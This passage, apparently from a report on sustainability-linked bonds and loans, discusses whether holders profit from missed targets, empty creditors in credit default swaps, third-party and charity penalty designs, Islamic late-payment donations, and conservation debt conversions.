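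Lenders could also act less visibly. A large investor could stop asking management about its progress, or decline to finance the equipment the company needs to meet its target, and outsiders could not easily prove that the step-up was the reason. Refusing a profitable loan to collect 25 basis points on an existing bond would usually lose the investor more than it gained. But it costs nothing to stop asking about progress, so if payments to holders do any harm, it may be by encouraging this kind of neglect.

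### Whether any holder has done so

There appears to be no documented case of an SLB holder trying to make an issuer miss its target. Investors have welcomed misses after the fact. Erik Bennike of the pension fund PensionDanmark told IPE that the first misses were "overall a positive development" because they proved that the bonds worked, though he worried that issuers might become discouraged. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* (2023) argued that misses should give investors confidence that targets are ambitious. Both comments were about the market as a whole, and neither suggested that investors should help a company fail.

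Investors have also defended their right to the payments by resisting step-downs when issuers explored them, according to IFR's *Issuers push for carrot, not stick, in sustainability-linked bonds*. A fairly priced step-down would have given investors the same stake in a miss as a step-up, so their resistance suggests that they doubted they would get a fair price, or simply preferred receiving extra money to giving some up.

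Issuers' environmental records show no sign of sabotage either. Berrada and colleagues found that after issuing SLBs, companies reduced their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not issued them. Some issuers may have already planned to cut emissions and issued SLBs for that reason, so the result does not show that the bonds caused the cuts. It also does not rule out that a few bondholders were unhelpful.

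The silence so far may partly reflect who owns the bonds. GlobalCapital observes that investors in sustainable debt mostly want to do good and are unlikely to bet on failure. Erlandsson would like more investors to do so. If more do, or if penalties become much larger, bondholders' past behaviour will be a weaker guide to how they will act.

### Creditors who profit from default

Creditors in the credit default swap market have acted on an interest in failure. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the loss on a stated amount of the company's debt. The buyer can own more protection than debt, or no debt at all. A lender with enough protection may prefer default to a rescue. Lawyers call such a lender an empty creditor because it keeps its rights over the company but no longer bears the risk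 of loss.

*Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2011) shows why insuring lenders against default has advantages as well as drawbacks. Suppose a company owes a lender $100 and is worth $80 if it keeps operating but $50 if it closes. An uninsured lender might accept $60 to avoid a closure, and a company that knows this may demand a reduction even when it could pay more. If swaps guarantee the lender $75 after a default, the lender will refuse anything less, and the company will have to pay $75 to stay open. But if the guarantee is $90, the company can't afford any offer the lender would accept, so it closes even though it was worth more open. In the model, lenders buy too much protection, which causes too many bankruptcies.

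A swap holder may induce a company to miss a payment, as the case of Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, shows. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, owned swaps on Hovnanian's debt. It offered the company cheap refinancing on terms that included skipping an interest payment on bonds held by Hovnanian's own subsidiary. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment of about $1 million, but missing it could trigger the swaps. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued. In April 2018 the US derivatives regulator warned that manufactured defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May, but made it before the grace period ended, after GSO and Solus settled. The industry later rewrote the standard contract so that a missed payment would normally trigger swaps only if it was connected to a real deterioration in the company's finances.

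In 2017 the hedge fund Aurelius claimed that Windstream, a telecoms company, had broken the terms of one of its bonds in a restructuring two years earlier. Aurelius owned a large share of that bond, and observers widely believed that it also owned swaps that would pay out if Windstream defaulted. Other bondholders voted to waive the alleged breach, but in February 2019 a federal judge ruled for Aurelius, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Although the court found that the breach was real, the case shows that a creditor with a reason to want a default can search old contracts for a breach that other lenders would have ignored.

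### Insurable interest and what differs in an SLB

Insurance law deals with this danger through the rule of insurable interest, which lets a person insure a ship or a life only if its loss would hurt them. The British Parliament imposed the rule on marine insurance in the 1740s and on life insurance in 1774, to stop people from gambling on disasters and causing them. For property, a related rule limits the payout to the actual loss. A shipowner who can recover only what the ship was worth has little reason to sink it. The buyer of a credit default swap, by contrast, can be paid without having lost anything.

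An SLB falls between the two. Its holder must own the company's debt and would normally suffer if the company got into serious trouble, which resembles an insurable interest. But the step-up is a fixed amount that does not depend on any loss, and Enel's holders benefited from this. A trader could also remove most of the credit risk by borrowing and selling an ordinary bond from the same company, leaving little more than a bet on the miss. For the General Mills bond, that bet would gain at most $1.22 per $100, before subtracting the cost of keeping the trade open for long.

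Two other differences make the comparison with Hovnanian and Windstream less alarming. A swap holder can receive tens of dollars per $100 of protection after a default, and the contract does not limit how much protection an investor may buy. A missed sustainability target, as Latham & Watkins points out, is not a default, so bondholders' remedy is the step-up, and they cannot use the miss to demand early repayment or force the company into bankruptcy.

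GSO and Hovnanian could both gain because the sellers of protection would have paid. In an SLB, the issuer pays the penalty itself, so it has a reason to avoid missing the target. A holder who wants it to miss is, as GlobalCapital puts it, "betting against the house". The issuer and holders can still both gain if they agree to abandon a target that is expensive to meet, so the holders' vote deserves more attention than the possibility of investors sabotaging a company.

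### Investors who stay away

The documented effect is milder. IPE reported that many responsible investors have avoided SLBs because they do not want to profit when a company breaks its sustainability commitments. These investors are the most likely to press a company about its emissions, and without them, people who care mainly about the return hold more of the bonds. Latham & Watkins notes that some sustainable funds may also have to sell after a missed target, or feel obliged to, although earlier misses did not always lead to heavy selling.

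Nobody seems to have measured how much money investors withhold for this reason. If the amount were large, SLBs that pay holders when a target is missed should sell at a discount. The price comparison by Feldhütter and colleagues shows no clear discount, though its margin of error does not rule out a small one.

Experts have mentioned other obstacles more often. In *Reforming Sustainability-Linked Bonds by Strengthening Investor Trust*, de Mariz, Bosmans and colleagues (2024) asked 14 sustainable finance specialists what was holding the market back. A third pointed to how issuers set their targets, another third to costs that outweighed the benefits for issuers, a quarter to the choice of what to measure, and 17% to penalties that were too mild. The reported answers do not include bondholders profiting from missed targets, but the survey was multiple-choice and may not have offered that option.

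## Why paying a third party changes the incentives, and what it costs

General Mills could have promised its penalty of $1.25 million a year to a climate charity instead of its bondholders. The company would have had the same reason to meet its target, since a miss would have cost it the same amount, but its bondholders would have had nothing to gain from a miss.

In a contract between two parties, whatever the issuer loses through the penalty, the holder gains, so a penalty large enough to worry the issuer also gives the holder a large gain if the target is missed. The same problem arises when colleagues share the profits of joint work, or when a careless buyer can wear out a product under warranty. Economists who studied teams in the 1980s suggested bringing in an outsider, but soon found that outsiders cause other problems. In the early 2000s, two law professors proposed a similar solution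 for contracts such as warranties.

### The outsider in a team

Suppose two partners each decide whether to do work that takes $60 worth of effort and adds $100 to their firm's earnings. Neither can check how hard the other works. If they share earnings equally, a partner who works gets only $50 of the extra $100, so neither does the work, even though it adds more than the effort is worth.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that if partners divide everything the firm earns among themselves, no rule for dividing it, even one with unequal shares, gets them all to work as hard as they should. The intuition, as Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, is that someone who shirks enjoys the whole benefit of doing less but bears only part of the loss.

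The partners could instead agree that neither gets anything unless the firm earns the full $200. A partner who expects the other to work then gets $40 by working (a $100 share minus $60 of effort) and nothing by shirking. But if one shirks anyway, the firm still has $100, and both would rather split it than give it up. Both can foresee this, so the threat of getting nothing is weak. They can make it credible by promising the money to an outsider if the firm falls short, because the outsider will insist on collecting it. Holmstrom saw this as a role for a firm's owner, and as an advantage of firms with separate owners over partnerships.

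The outsider now gains $100 if the partners fail. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this tempts the outsider to make them fail. In the example, the outsider could secretly pay one partner $50 to do nothing. That partner would earn $50 instead of $40, the outsider would keep the other $50, and the second partner would have worked for nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason firms supervise their workers more often than they use such contracts.

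Rasmusen found that a team can do without the outsider if its members dislike risk. After a shortfall, one member chosen at random takes everything and the others pay, and the fear of losing keeps everyone working. This lottery would not help much with a sustainability-linked bond (SLB), because a coin toss between issuer and holder costs each of them nothing on average, and large companies and funds hardly notice risks of this size.

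### The careless victim and anti-insurance

Cooter (1985), in *Unity in Tort, Contract, and Property*, described a related problem in accident and contract law called the paradox of compensation. Someone who pays nothing for the harm they cause has too little reason to take care. But a fully compensated victim also has too little reason to take care, or to help the other side keep its promise. To give both sides the right incentives, the payer should pay in full and the victim should receive nothing, which is impossible if the money goes directly to the victim.

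In *Anti-insurance*, Cooter and Porat (2002) proposed that the damages should go to a third party who has paid in advance for the right to them. This contract gives people more risk and so makes them more careful, the opposite of what ordinary insurance does.

*Anti-Insurance* (2001), an early draft by Cooter and Porat, gives the example of a buyer who will receive something worth 100 if the seller performs and damages of 100 if the seller does not. The buyer can raise the chance of performance from 70% to 90% by spending 5 on helping the seller. This would cut the expected loss by 20, from 30 to 10. But the buyer gets 100 either way, so a selfish buyer won't spend the 5, and no court could tell whether they had helped.

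Now suppose an outsider pays for the right to the damages. The buyer then loses 100 if the seller fails, and so has a reason to help. In one such deal, the seller pays 15 and the outsider pays 5, and the buyer receives the full 20. The seller's total expected cost falls from 30 to 25. The outsider pays 5 and expects to collect 10 in damages. The buyer also gains 5, after paying for the help and bearing a 10% chance of losing 100, so the three split the total gain of 15 equally.

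This example makes third-party payments look more effective for SLBs than they are. Cooter and Porat's buyer wants the seller to succeed because the buyer loses 100 if the seller fails. Enel's missed target does not seem to have cost its bondholders anything, so they probably wouldn't have cared whether Enel met it if the penalty had gone to a third party. Paying a third party removes a reason for investors to want failure, but they will want success only if they already have some other reason to.

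Who buys the claim also matters. At a 30% chance of a miss, a fair price for the claim on the whole General Mills issue would have been about $1.8 million. A hedge fund paying this would have had the same stake in a miss as all the bondholders combined, without the risk of owning the company's debt.

### Separating the payment from the award

Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, considered a different reason for separating what one side pays from what the other receives. The amount people might have to pay affects how careful they are, and the amount a victim might receive affects whether the victim sues. There is no reason the same amount should be right for both decisions.

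Suppose that victims' costs of going to trial are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and that each trial costs the injurer $20,000. If the injurer pays $60,000 and the victim receives all of it, the 60% of victims whose costs are below $60,000 will sue. The injurer's expected cost per accident is 60% of $80,000, or $48,000. If the injurer instead pays $100,000 and the victim receives only $40,000, 40% of victims will sue. Each trial now costs the injurer $120,000, so the expected cost per accident is still $48,000. The injurer takes just as much care, there are a third fewer trials, and the government keeps the remaining $60,000 from each one.

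Polinsky and Che conclude that the defendant's payment should be as high as possible, while the plaintiff's award should depend on how much society needs people to sue. For very serious harms, the award could exceed the payment, with the government making up the difference, although people might then invent injuries to collect the subsidy. Some American states already separated the two sums when the paper appeared. Winners of punitive damages kept 67% in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in some circumstances, 25% in Iowa, and the rest went to public funds.

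Paying bondholders when a company misses its target also rewards them for detecting and proving the miss. Repsol's bondholders had a reason to insist on the old way of measuring carbon intensity, under which the company had missed its target. They would not have had that reason if the penalty had gone to charity. Losing this incentive matters little when a company publishes a clear figure that an outside reviewer has checked, because anyone can read it. It matters more when the method is disputed, because someone has to pay for lawyers and engineers.

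Even under an ordinary step-up, a bondholder may gain less from proving a miss than the dispute would cost. A fund with $10 million of the General Mills bonds would have gained about $122,000 from a miss, so it would not have spent $200,000 to prove one. A fund with a quarter of the issue would have gained about $1.5 million and might have. If holders received only a tenth of the penalty, the larger fund would not have spent the money either.

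Polinsky and Che's reasoning suggests raising the total penalty and leaving holders a small share of it. A penalty of $2.5 million a year, with a tenth going to holders, would cost General Mills twice as much as the one in its actual bond, and holders would gain only a fifth as much from a missed target. But the larger the third party's share, the more the issuer and holders can gain by agreeing not to pay it.

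### How waivers become attractive

Let P be the penalty and a the share that goes to the holders. After a miss, the issuer loses P, the holders gain aP, and the third-party recipient gains the remaining (1 − a)P. If the holders waive the penalty, the issuer saves P and the holders give up aP. The issuer and holders are together better off by (1 − a)P, which the recipient loses.

For one year's penalty on the General Mills bond, P is $1.25 million:

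| Holders' share (a) | Holders' gain from a miss | Joint gain to issuer and holders from a waiver | Payment to holders that leaves both better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 million | $0 | None |
| 0.5 | $625,000 | $625,000 | Between $625,000 and $1.25 million |
| 0 | $0 | $1.25 million | Anything up to $1.25 million |

Each dollar of the penalty P that the contract redirects from the holders to a third party reduces the holders' gain from a miss by a dollar and increases what they and the issuer can jointly gain from a waiver by a dollar, so the two gains always add up to P. If the holders and a charity were each due half of a $1.25 million penalty, the issuer could offer the holders $900,000 to waive it. The issuer would save $350,000, the holders would be $275,000 better off, and the charity would lose $625,000.

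An issuer that expects such a deal will worry about the price of the waiver instead of the penalty. Polinsky and Che noticed the same danger in out-of-court settlements. In their main model, the victim makes a final demand, so the injurer pays as much as a trial would have cost it. If the injurer makes the final offer instead, it can settle for much less, so it will take less care. Bond issuers usually make the offer when they ask holders to change a contract, so their position is closer to the second case.

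The model assumes that the company has already missed its target or will certainly miss it. If the company could still meet the target for less than the penalty, it would do so, and the holders would receive no penalty. An agreement to drop the target would then save the company the cost of meeting it, and the holders would lose nothing. This is true whoever the recipient is, so paying a charity doesn't change how attractive the agreement is.

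In uncertain cases, though, paying a charity removes a useful check on relaxing the target. Holders who might receive a step-up have a reason to ask for something in return for relaxing it. If the money would go to a charity, they give up no money by agreeing.

### Who could stop a waiver

A waiver is harder to arrange when many investors own the bond. The issuer has to find them and persuade enough of them to vote, and in the half-share example a fund with 2% of the bonds would gain only $5,500.

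American law may also protect an ordinary step-up. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 generally prevents a majority of bondholders from taking away another holder's right to interest when it falls due, and this seems to cover the extra interest owed after a missed target. A donation is not owed to any bondholder, so a majority could probably waive it more easily, depending on the contract.

Most bonds also have a trustee, usually a bank or specialist firm that acts for the holders as a group. It typically earns a flat fee, so it gains nothing from a miss or from any payment for a waiver. It therefore has little incentive to excuse a miss, but also little incentive to look for one. The trustee would normally follow the holders' vote, even a vote to deprive a charity of its money. To prevent that, the contract would have to give the trustee a separate duty to the charity.

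The recipient could defend the penalty if it had the right to sue or to veto changes. Naming the recipient in the contract may not be enough. Cooter and Porat cite a Louisiana case from 1861, in which hatters had agreed to close their shops on Sundays. Anyone who broke the agreement was to pay $100 to an orphanage. The orphanage sued a hatter who had opened on several Sundays, and lost. The court thought it "a strained and unnatural construction" to say the hatters had made the agreement in order to donate to the orphans.

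Modern law makes it easier for outsiders to enforce a contract. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says they can. But the parties can exclude this right, and bond contracts often do.

Once a recipient has an enforceable right to the full penalty, the issuer and holders can no longer share the savings from a waiver. The recipient could still give up its claim, but it would lose exactly what the issuer saved, leaving no gain for the two to divide. It might still do so if it has other business with the issuer. For example, a charity might waive a $1.25 million penalty to keep the goodwill of a company that gives it $2 million a year. Cooter and Porat worried about secret agreements of this kind and suggested choosing an outsider with a reputation to protect, such as a consumer organisation.

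A veto can also block sensible changes to a contract, such as revising a target after the company sells the business it covered. Cooter and Porat warn that if revising the target counts as keeping the promise, the two original parties have a reason to revise it just to avoid paying, but if it counts as breaking the promise, they may keep an obsolete target. An outsider could agree to a good revision but might demand money first. Cooter and Porat therefore thought their contracts best suited to stable and predictable things, such as car transmissions, whereas corporate emissions over five or ten years are neither stable nor predictable.

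### What the issuer gives up

Paying a third party also makes the bond more expensive for the issuer. With a step-up, investors pay a higher price upfront, which should roughly cover the expected penalties, or about $1.8 million for General Mills at a 30% chance of a miss. If the penalty went to a charity, the company would have expected to pay the same amount but would have received nothing for it upfront.

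The charity version costs nothing for a company certain to meet its target. A company certain to miss would pay the full $6.1 million, with no higher bond price to offset it, and would do better to issue an ordinary bond. That could be useful because it would keep companies with little intention of meeting their targets out of the market, but it would also put off honest companies with difficult targets, the ones investors should most want to attract.

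Cooter and Porat's advance payment would solve this problem. If a foundation paid General Mills $1.8 million for the right to the penalty, the company would be no worse off on average than with a step-up. But the foundation would then be using charitable funds to speculate that the company will miss its target, which its trustees might find hard to explain.

### Paying investors for success

An outsider can also pay investors when things go well. Cooter and Porat describe this as the mirror image of their penalty contract. In one example, a manufacturer and a sales agent split the profits from selling computers, so each has only half the incentive to work. An outsider takes a fixed fee in advance and then matches their profits, so each receives the full amount. Both now want to sell as much as possible, but also to exaggerate their sales.

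The World Bank's "rhino bond" uses outside money in this way. The bank issued the five-year, $150 million bond in March 2022 to help protect black rhinos in two South African reserves, according to its *Investors Join Landmark Wildlife Conservation Bond to Support Black Rhinos* (2022). Instead of paying investors coupons, the bank sends that money to the reserves, about $9 million in total according to *Rhino Bond* by Norad, Norway's development agency. Investors get their $150 million back in March 2027 whatever happens to the rhinos.

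They may also receive a success payment that depends on how fast the rhino population has grown. A $13.76 million grant from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international environmental fund, covers this payment (World Bank, *South Africa Pioneers Innovative Wildlife Conservation Bond to Protect Black Rhinos*, 2022).

Investors give up $9 million in interest, or $6 per $100 of bonds over the five years, and can receive a success payment of up to about $9.17 per $100. Ignoring the delay in payment, they would finish about $3.17 ahead if they received the largest payment and $6 behind if the rhino population did not grow. The gap between these results is more than seven times what a General Mills bondholder could have gained from a missed target, and the rhino bond's investors gain from success instead.

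After four years, the rhino population was growing at nearly 8% a year, about double the top target, according to the World Bank's *South Africa* (2026). If growth stays above that target in the final calculation, investors should receive the full $13.76 million.

The rhino population's growth is weak evidence that giving investors a stake in success improves results. Investors do not run the reserves, and the $9 million that went to conservation regardless of the outcome probably helped more than anything they did. The bank's results also do not show how fast the population would have grown without the bond.

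The World Bank also owes no more if the rhinos fail to multiply. The structure transfers the project's risks to investors, as the GEF (2026) says, and the issuer bears none of them. A similar bond for a company would give its investors a reason to encourage it but would put no new pressure on the company itself. An outsider could add a success payment to a bond with an ordinary penalty. To make holders of the General Mills bond prefer success to the step-up, the outsider would have had to promise them more than $6.1 million if the company met the target. The company met it easily, so the outsider would have had to pay.

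The outsider also saves money when the project fails. If the rhinos had not multiplied, the GEF would have kept its $13.76 million. A fund that exists to protect the environment is unlikely to want the project to fail, and it is a much safer payer than a profit-seeking investor would be. But the investors benefit if the rhinos are overcounted, so the counters should be independent of both the investors and the GEF.

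### Three tests for a penalty

It helps to judge any choice of recipient by whether the issuer really pays, whether the recipient can profit by causing or declaring a miss, and whether anyone with legal standing wants to collect.

An issuer does not really pay if it can repay the bond before the step-up begins, send the penalty to a foundation it controls, or count a donation that it would have made anyway. The World Bank, which issued the rhino bond, does not pay either, because the bond was designed without a penalty for the issuer.

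A recipient's financial interest in a missed target is harmless if the recipient can't influence the result. A small charity, for example, can do little to raise a food company's emissions. That interest becomes dangerous if the charity also certifies the figures or decides which factories count, because it could then award itself the money. A hedge fund that had bought the right to the penalty would also need monitoring, because it could afford to look for technical breaches.

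The orphanage in Louisiana wanted to collect but had no standing to sue. A bond trustee usually has standing but no financial reason to use it. Holders of an ordinary step-up bond have both standing and a financial reason to sue, which is the best argument for paying them. A third-party design can match this if the recipient has its own right to sue and if an independent reviewer, paid the same fee whatever it finds, decides whether the issuer has missed its target.

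## Penalties paid to charities and public funds

A donation clause requires a borrower that misses its target to pay the penalty to a charity instead of its lenders. Someone has to choose the charity, calculate the sum, check that the borrower has paid and act if it hasn't. The published contract terms define the sum precisely but are vague about almost all of the other steps.

### How a donation clause works

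The Chancery Lane Project's *Green or Sustainability-Linked Lending Requirement* (2024) is a free template for a donation clause, though the project no longer maintains it. The clause penalises the banks rather than the borrower. Each bank must confirm every year that a minimum share of its lending (the draft suggests 10%) is green, sustainability-linked or consistent with the Paris climate agreement. If a bank can't, the borrower may pay it a margin 0.25 percentage points lower, and "shall donate an amount equal to the ESG Margin Reduction to an Environmental Charity".

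For a bank with a £40 million share of the loan, the reduction comes to £100,000 a year. The bank loses that sum, the charity gains it, and the borrower pays the same total as before.

Under The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024), the margin goes up if the borrower meets fewer than half of its targets, and the banks keep the increase. A clause could easily require the borrower to give that increase to charity instead and pay the banks only their ordinary margin.

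The donation clause lets the borrower choose the charity. The borrower pays on each interest date until the bank supplies the missing confirmation, and can ask the agent (the bank that administers the loan) to confirm the amount. The borrower does not have to produce a receipt or show that the charity is independent of it.

The clause also does not specify what happens if the borrower never donates. It exempts breaches of its confidentiality rules from the loan's general default provisions but makes no such exception for an unpaid donation, so the lenders could probably treat non-payment as a default. They would have little reason to, because the bank with the strongest grievance, the one whose margin fell, would not receive the money.

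In an ordinary sustainability-linked loan, the amount the borrower pays depends on a certificate of performance that it delivers each year. Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023) explains that, under draft terms from the Loan Market Association, the industry's trade body in London, a borrower that paid too little because a certificate was wrong must make up the difference. The draft does not cover a borrower that paid too much, though some borrowers have negotiated a refund. Getting a refund from a charity would be harder, since it may already have spent the money. A late report can also count as a failure to meet every target, so under a donation clause built on these terms, a company that reported late could owe money to charity even if it had met its targets.

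### Who checks the charity

Some lenders have agreed to set extra margin aside for charity because they do not want to be seen profiting from a borrower's poor performance. *Responsible Capital*, a review of SLLs by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls this an elegant solution "on its face" but cautions that lenders then have to make sure the charity does good work and spends the money as intended. Banks' experience in assessing whether companies can repay loans does little to prepare them to judge a reforestation charity.

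Norton Rose Fulbright had also seen loans in which the borrower put the extra interest into an agreed green project, which the lenders still had to monitor. Other lenders kept the extra interest.

Slaughter and May found "sound conceptual arguments" for sending margin adjustments to charity, an arrangement lawyers call a pay-away. The firm suggested that pay-aways may not have spread because the parties can find it hard to agree on a cause. Another likely reason is that the sums are small, and legal fees for a few meetings about the choice of charity could use up a good part of them. For borrowers with strong credit ratings, the firm put the typical adjustment at between 2.5 and 5 basis points in total, or at most £50,000 a year on a £100 million loan.

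The Loan Market Association's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) require an outside expert to verify whether the borrower met its targets. They do not require an equivalent check on a donation or give guidance on who should receive the extra margin.

A&O Shearman thought the market might need further guidance on giving away the gains from poor performance. Its proposal to make donations or offsets standard would at least save each issuer and its investors from negotiating the question from scratch. The alternative is to rely on the investors who have pledged to donate their step-ups. The firm did not name them, and there appears to be no public record of what they have given. A pledge binds only the investor who made it, and lapses when that investor sells the bond. Many bondholders are also fund managers, who may need permission from their clients to give away the clients' income.

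### A property company's two-way donation

Great Portland Estates, a London property company, built donations into a £450 million credit line from five banks. The loan had a headline margin of 90 basis points, which could rise or fall by up to 2.5 basis points depending on the energy use of the company's buildings, the carbon emitted in constructing new ones, and biodiversity across its properties. The company announced that it would give the full amount of any adjustment to registered environmental charities, whether the margin rose or fell.

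If the company had borrowed the full amount for a year, the largest adjustment would have been £112,500. The announcement implies that any increase would go to charity in place of the banks. On that reading, the margin would divide as follows, in basis points:

| | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Banks receive | 87.5 | 90 |
| Charities receive | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GPE pays in total | 90 | 92.5 |

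The charities receive the same amount either way, so they have no reason to hope for a miss. The banks still do, because their margin falls after a good result and stays at the headline rate after a bad one. They earn 2.5 basis points more after the worst result than after the best, compared with 5 in an ordinary two-way loan. To remove this incentive completely, the contract would have to keep the banks' margin at 90 basis points whatever the result.

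The donation also halves the company's incentive. In an ordinary loan, the company would pay 87.5 basis points after the best result and 92.5 after the worst, a gap of 5. Giving away the discount reduces that gap to 2.5. A penalty gives the borrower the same incentive even if the money is donated, but a discount gives it none if it must donate the savings. A Thames Water loan described in Euromoney's *ESG* seems to have had this problem, since the margin could move by 5% to 10% around its starting level and any benefit would go to charity.

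GPE also included margin adjustments in two later loans, one for £150 million and one for £525 million that replaced the original loan. Driver (2025), in *Investment*, reported that the adjustments in the replacement loan were consistent with the company's existing bank arrangements, so the donations may have continued.

### Barceló and the Japanese bonds

The Spanish hotel group Barceló has agreed to pay for a football school in Uganda if it misses its sustainability targets, according to Economía Digital's *El coste de no ser sostenible para Barceló* (2026) ("The cost to Barceló of not being sustainable"). It aims to cut carbon dioxide emissions per stay by 3.4% and increase its contributions to foundations by 5%.

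Naming the project in advance avoids a dispute over which charity to choose, and anyone can check whether a school exists. But the school has no obvious connection with hotel emissions, so the penalty would do nothing to repair the failure. A charitable penalty is also an odd choice for the contributions target. If the company gave too little to foundations one year, it would have to pay for a school, and that payment might count towards its contributions the next year unless the contract prevents it.

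Bonds that require a donation or the purchase of offsets when a target is missed are issued mainly by Japanese companies. Feldhütter and colleagues name ten of the largest issuers of such bonds in their price sample. Nine are Japanese, including the food company Ajinomoto, the airline ANA and the sportswear maker Asics, and the tenth is the Singaporean telecoms company SingTel.

Another of the nine, the electronics manufacturer TDK, raised ¥40 billion with a seven-year bond in December 2021. It promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of sales by 30% between the financial years ending in March 2015 and March 2026, and to get half its electricity from renewable sources by the end of that period. It also had to keep a score of A or A− for 2025 from CDP, which grades companies on their climate disclosures. As an illustration, a one-off donation of 0.1% of the bond's value would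 be ¥40 million, or about $260,000 at ¥155 to the dollar.

No company's donation after a missed target appears to have been widely reported. Some may have gone unnoticed because the sums are small and loan terms are usually private. GPE probably didn't make one early on, since its *Annual Results 2021* (2021) reported "strong outperformance against ESG targets". We therefore know little about whether companies pay these penalties promptly, or to whom. Islamic banks have much more experience collecting penalties for charity.

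### Late payment in Islamic finance

Islamic law forbids *riba*, which most scholars take to include any extra charge for giving a debtor more time. A conventional bank charges penalty interest on a late instalment and keeps it. An Islamic bank is not allowed to do this, but if paying late costs nothing, customers who could pay on time have a reason to wait.

The problem is greatest in *murabaha*, a common form of credit in which the bank buys something and resells it to the customer at a higher price. For example, it might buy a car for $20,000 and sell it for $23,000, payable over three years. The parties fix the price on the day of the sale, so the bank can't raise it if the customer falls behind on payments.

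Many banks deal with this by having the customer promise, in the original contract, to give a stated sum to charity for any late payment. The Pakistani scholar Muhammad Taqi Usmani, an influential supporter of the arrangement, relied on early jurists of the Maliki school who had held that courts could enforce such a promise. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions, a standard-setting body in Bahrain, permits the arrangement only if the bank's Sharia board, the scholars who supervise its compliance with Islamic law, knows that the money goes to charity and does not benefit the bank.

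The bank usually collects the money and keeps it in a separate charity account. Islamic banks in Pakistan disclose in their annual reports how much late customers have paid into these accounts and how much they have given to causes such as health and education. The arrangement therefore has a collector with legal standing, a supervisor who knows where the money went, and published figures, all of which the model clause for green lending lacks.

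Malaysia's central bank lets banks keep the part of a late-payment charge that compensates them for their actual loss (*ta'widh*), but a penalty meant to deter lateness (*gharamah*) must go to charity. This is close to Polinsky and Che's idea of separating what one side pays from what the other receives. The lender recovers its costs, so it has a reason to pursue late payers, but it can't profit from their lateness.

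The comparison with SLBs is weaker in one respect, because an Islamic bank wants its customer to pay on time even without a penalty, whereas bondholders might not care about a missed emissions target if there were no step-up.

Islamic banks are also tempted to waive the penalty for good customers, since they lose no money by doing so. The rule stops the lender from profiting from a delay, but some critics object that the customer still pays more for being late.

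### Conservation funds in government debt

Governments have agreed to similar penalties as part of debt conversions, in which a country replaces expensive debt with cheaper debt and spends some of the savings on conservation. In November 2021 Belize bought back bonds with a face value of $553 million at 55 cents on the dollar. To do this, it borrowed $364 million from a subsidiary of The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity. The subsidiary raised the money through bonds arranged by Credit Suisse. A US government agency insured the loan, which made it cheaper.

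In return, Belize promised to spend about $4 million a year on marine conservation for 20 years and to protect 30% of its ocean by 2026, with milestones along the way. Much of the annual spending goes through an independent conservation fund. If the government misses a milestone, it owes the fund more.

Barbados refinanced $150 million of debt in 2022 to pay for marine conservation, and $300 million in 2024 to pay for better sewage treatment and water supplies. Its agreements direct penalties for missed targets to an environmental fund instead of to lenders.

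This design has an advantage over Barceló's football school, because the penalty pays for more of the work the borrower failed to do. If Belize is slow to protect its reefs, the conservation fund gets more money to protect them. The lender is also a subsidiary of a conservation charity, so a party that can enforce the contract wants the reefs protected for their own sake.

It is less certain that the government bears the whole penalty. The fund spends its money in Belize, partly on work that the government might otherwise have to pay for, such as patrolling marine reserves. If the government owed an extra $1 million and then cut its own conservation budget by $600,000, the penalty would cost it only $400,000, and the reefs would gain only that much. A company that paid a public fund in its own country could not recover the money so easily, although the government might then reduce its contribution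 to the fund.

### What investors pay for a donation bond

If investors dislike profiting from failure, they might pay more for a bond that sends the penalty elsewhere. The best available evidence comes from Feldhütter and colleagues, who found 24 bonds, issued by 18 companies, with a penalty of donations or offsets. Holders of these bonds receive the same payments whether or not the company meets its target, so hope of extra interest can't explain a difference in price. Across 4,509 daily comparisons, these bonds yielded an average of 1.89 basis points less than ordinary bonds from the same companies.

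A saving of 1.9 basis points on a bond the size of General Mills' is worth $95,000 a year, or $950,000 over ten years. If the chance of missing the target is 30%, the company's expected donations are about $2.1 million before discounting, more than twice the saving.

A very small donation, however, can be less than the issuer saves on borrowing. On TDK's bond, a saving of 1.9 basis points would be worth about ¥53 million over seven years, more than the illustrative donation of ¥40 million. An issuer on those terms could miss every target, pay the whole penalty and still save money. If the average saving applies, the same is true for any one-off donation below about 0.13% of the amount borrowed on a seven-year bond.

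The result shows that investors did not demand a noticeably higher yield for giving up the step-up, so an issuer has less reason to worry that nobody would buy the bond.

The difference of 0.7 basis points between step-up bonds and donation and offset bonds reflects differences between the companies that issued them. It does not show that investors prefer donations to step-ups. Testing that would require knowing how much investors pay for the sustainability label on step-up bonds, separately from the chance of extra interest. The estimate of 1.18 basis points for that label instead applies the pattern found in the donation and offset bonds to the companies that issued step-ups.

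The researchers also pooled donations with offsets, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. The issuers were smaller and had better credit ratings than the companies that issued step-up bonds, and each notch of better rating was associated with about 1.6 basis points of additional saving. An American company with a weaker rating might save nothing.

Even the 1.89 basis point premium may reflect how easily the bonds trade rather than a reward for sustainability. The same may be true of the larger premium on bonds that pay penalties to their holders.

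### Whether tax relief softens the penalty

Companies can often deduct charitable gifts from their taxable profits, but they can usually deduct interest too, so tax relief doesn't make a donation cheaper than a step-up of the same size. At the US federal rate of 21%, a $1.25 million step-up and a fully deductible $1.25 million donation each cost a company $987,500 after tax. A fine of that size would generally cost more, because companies usually can't deduct fines.

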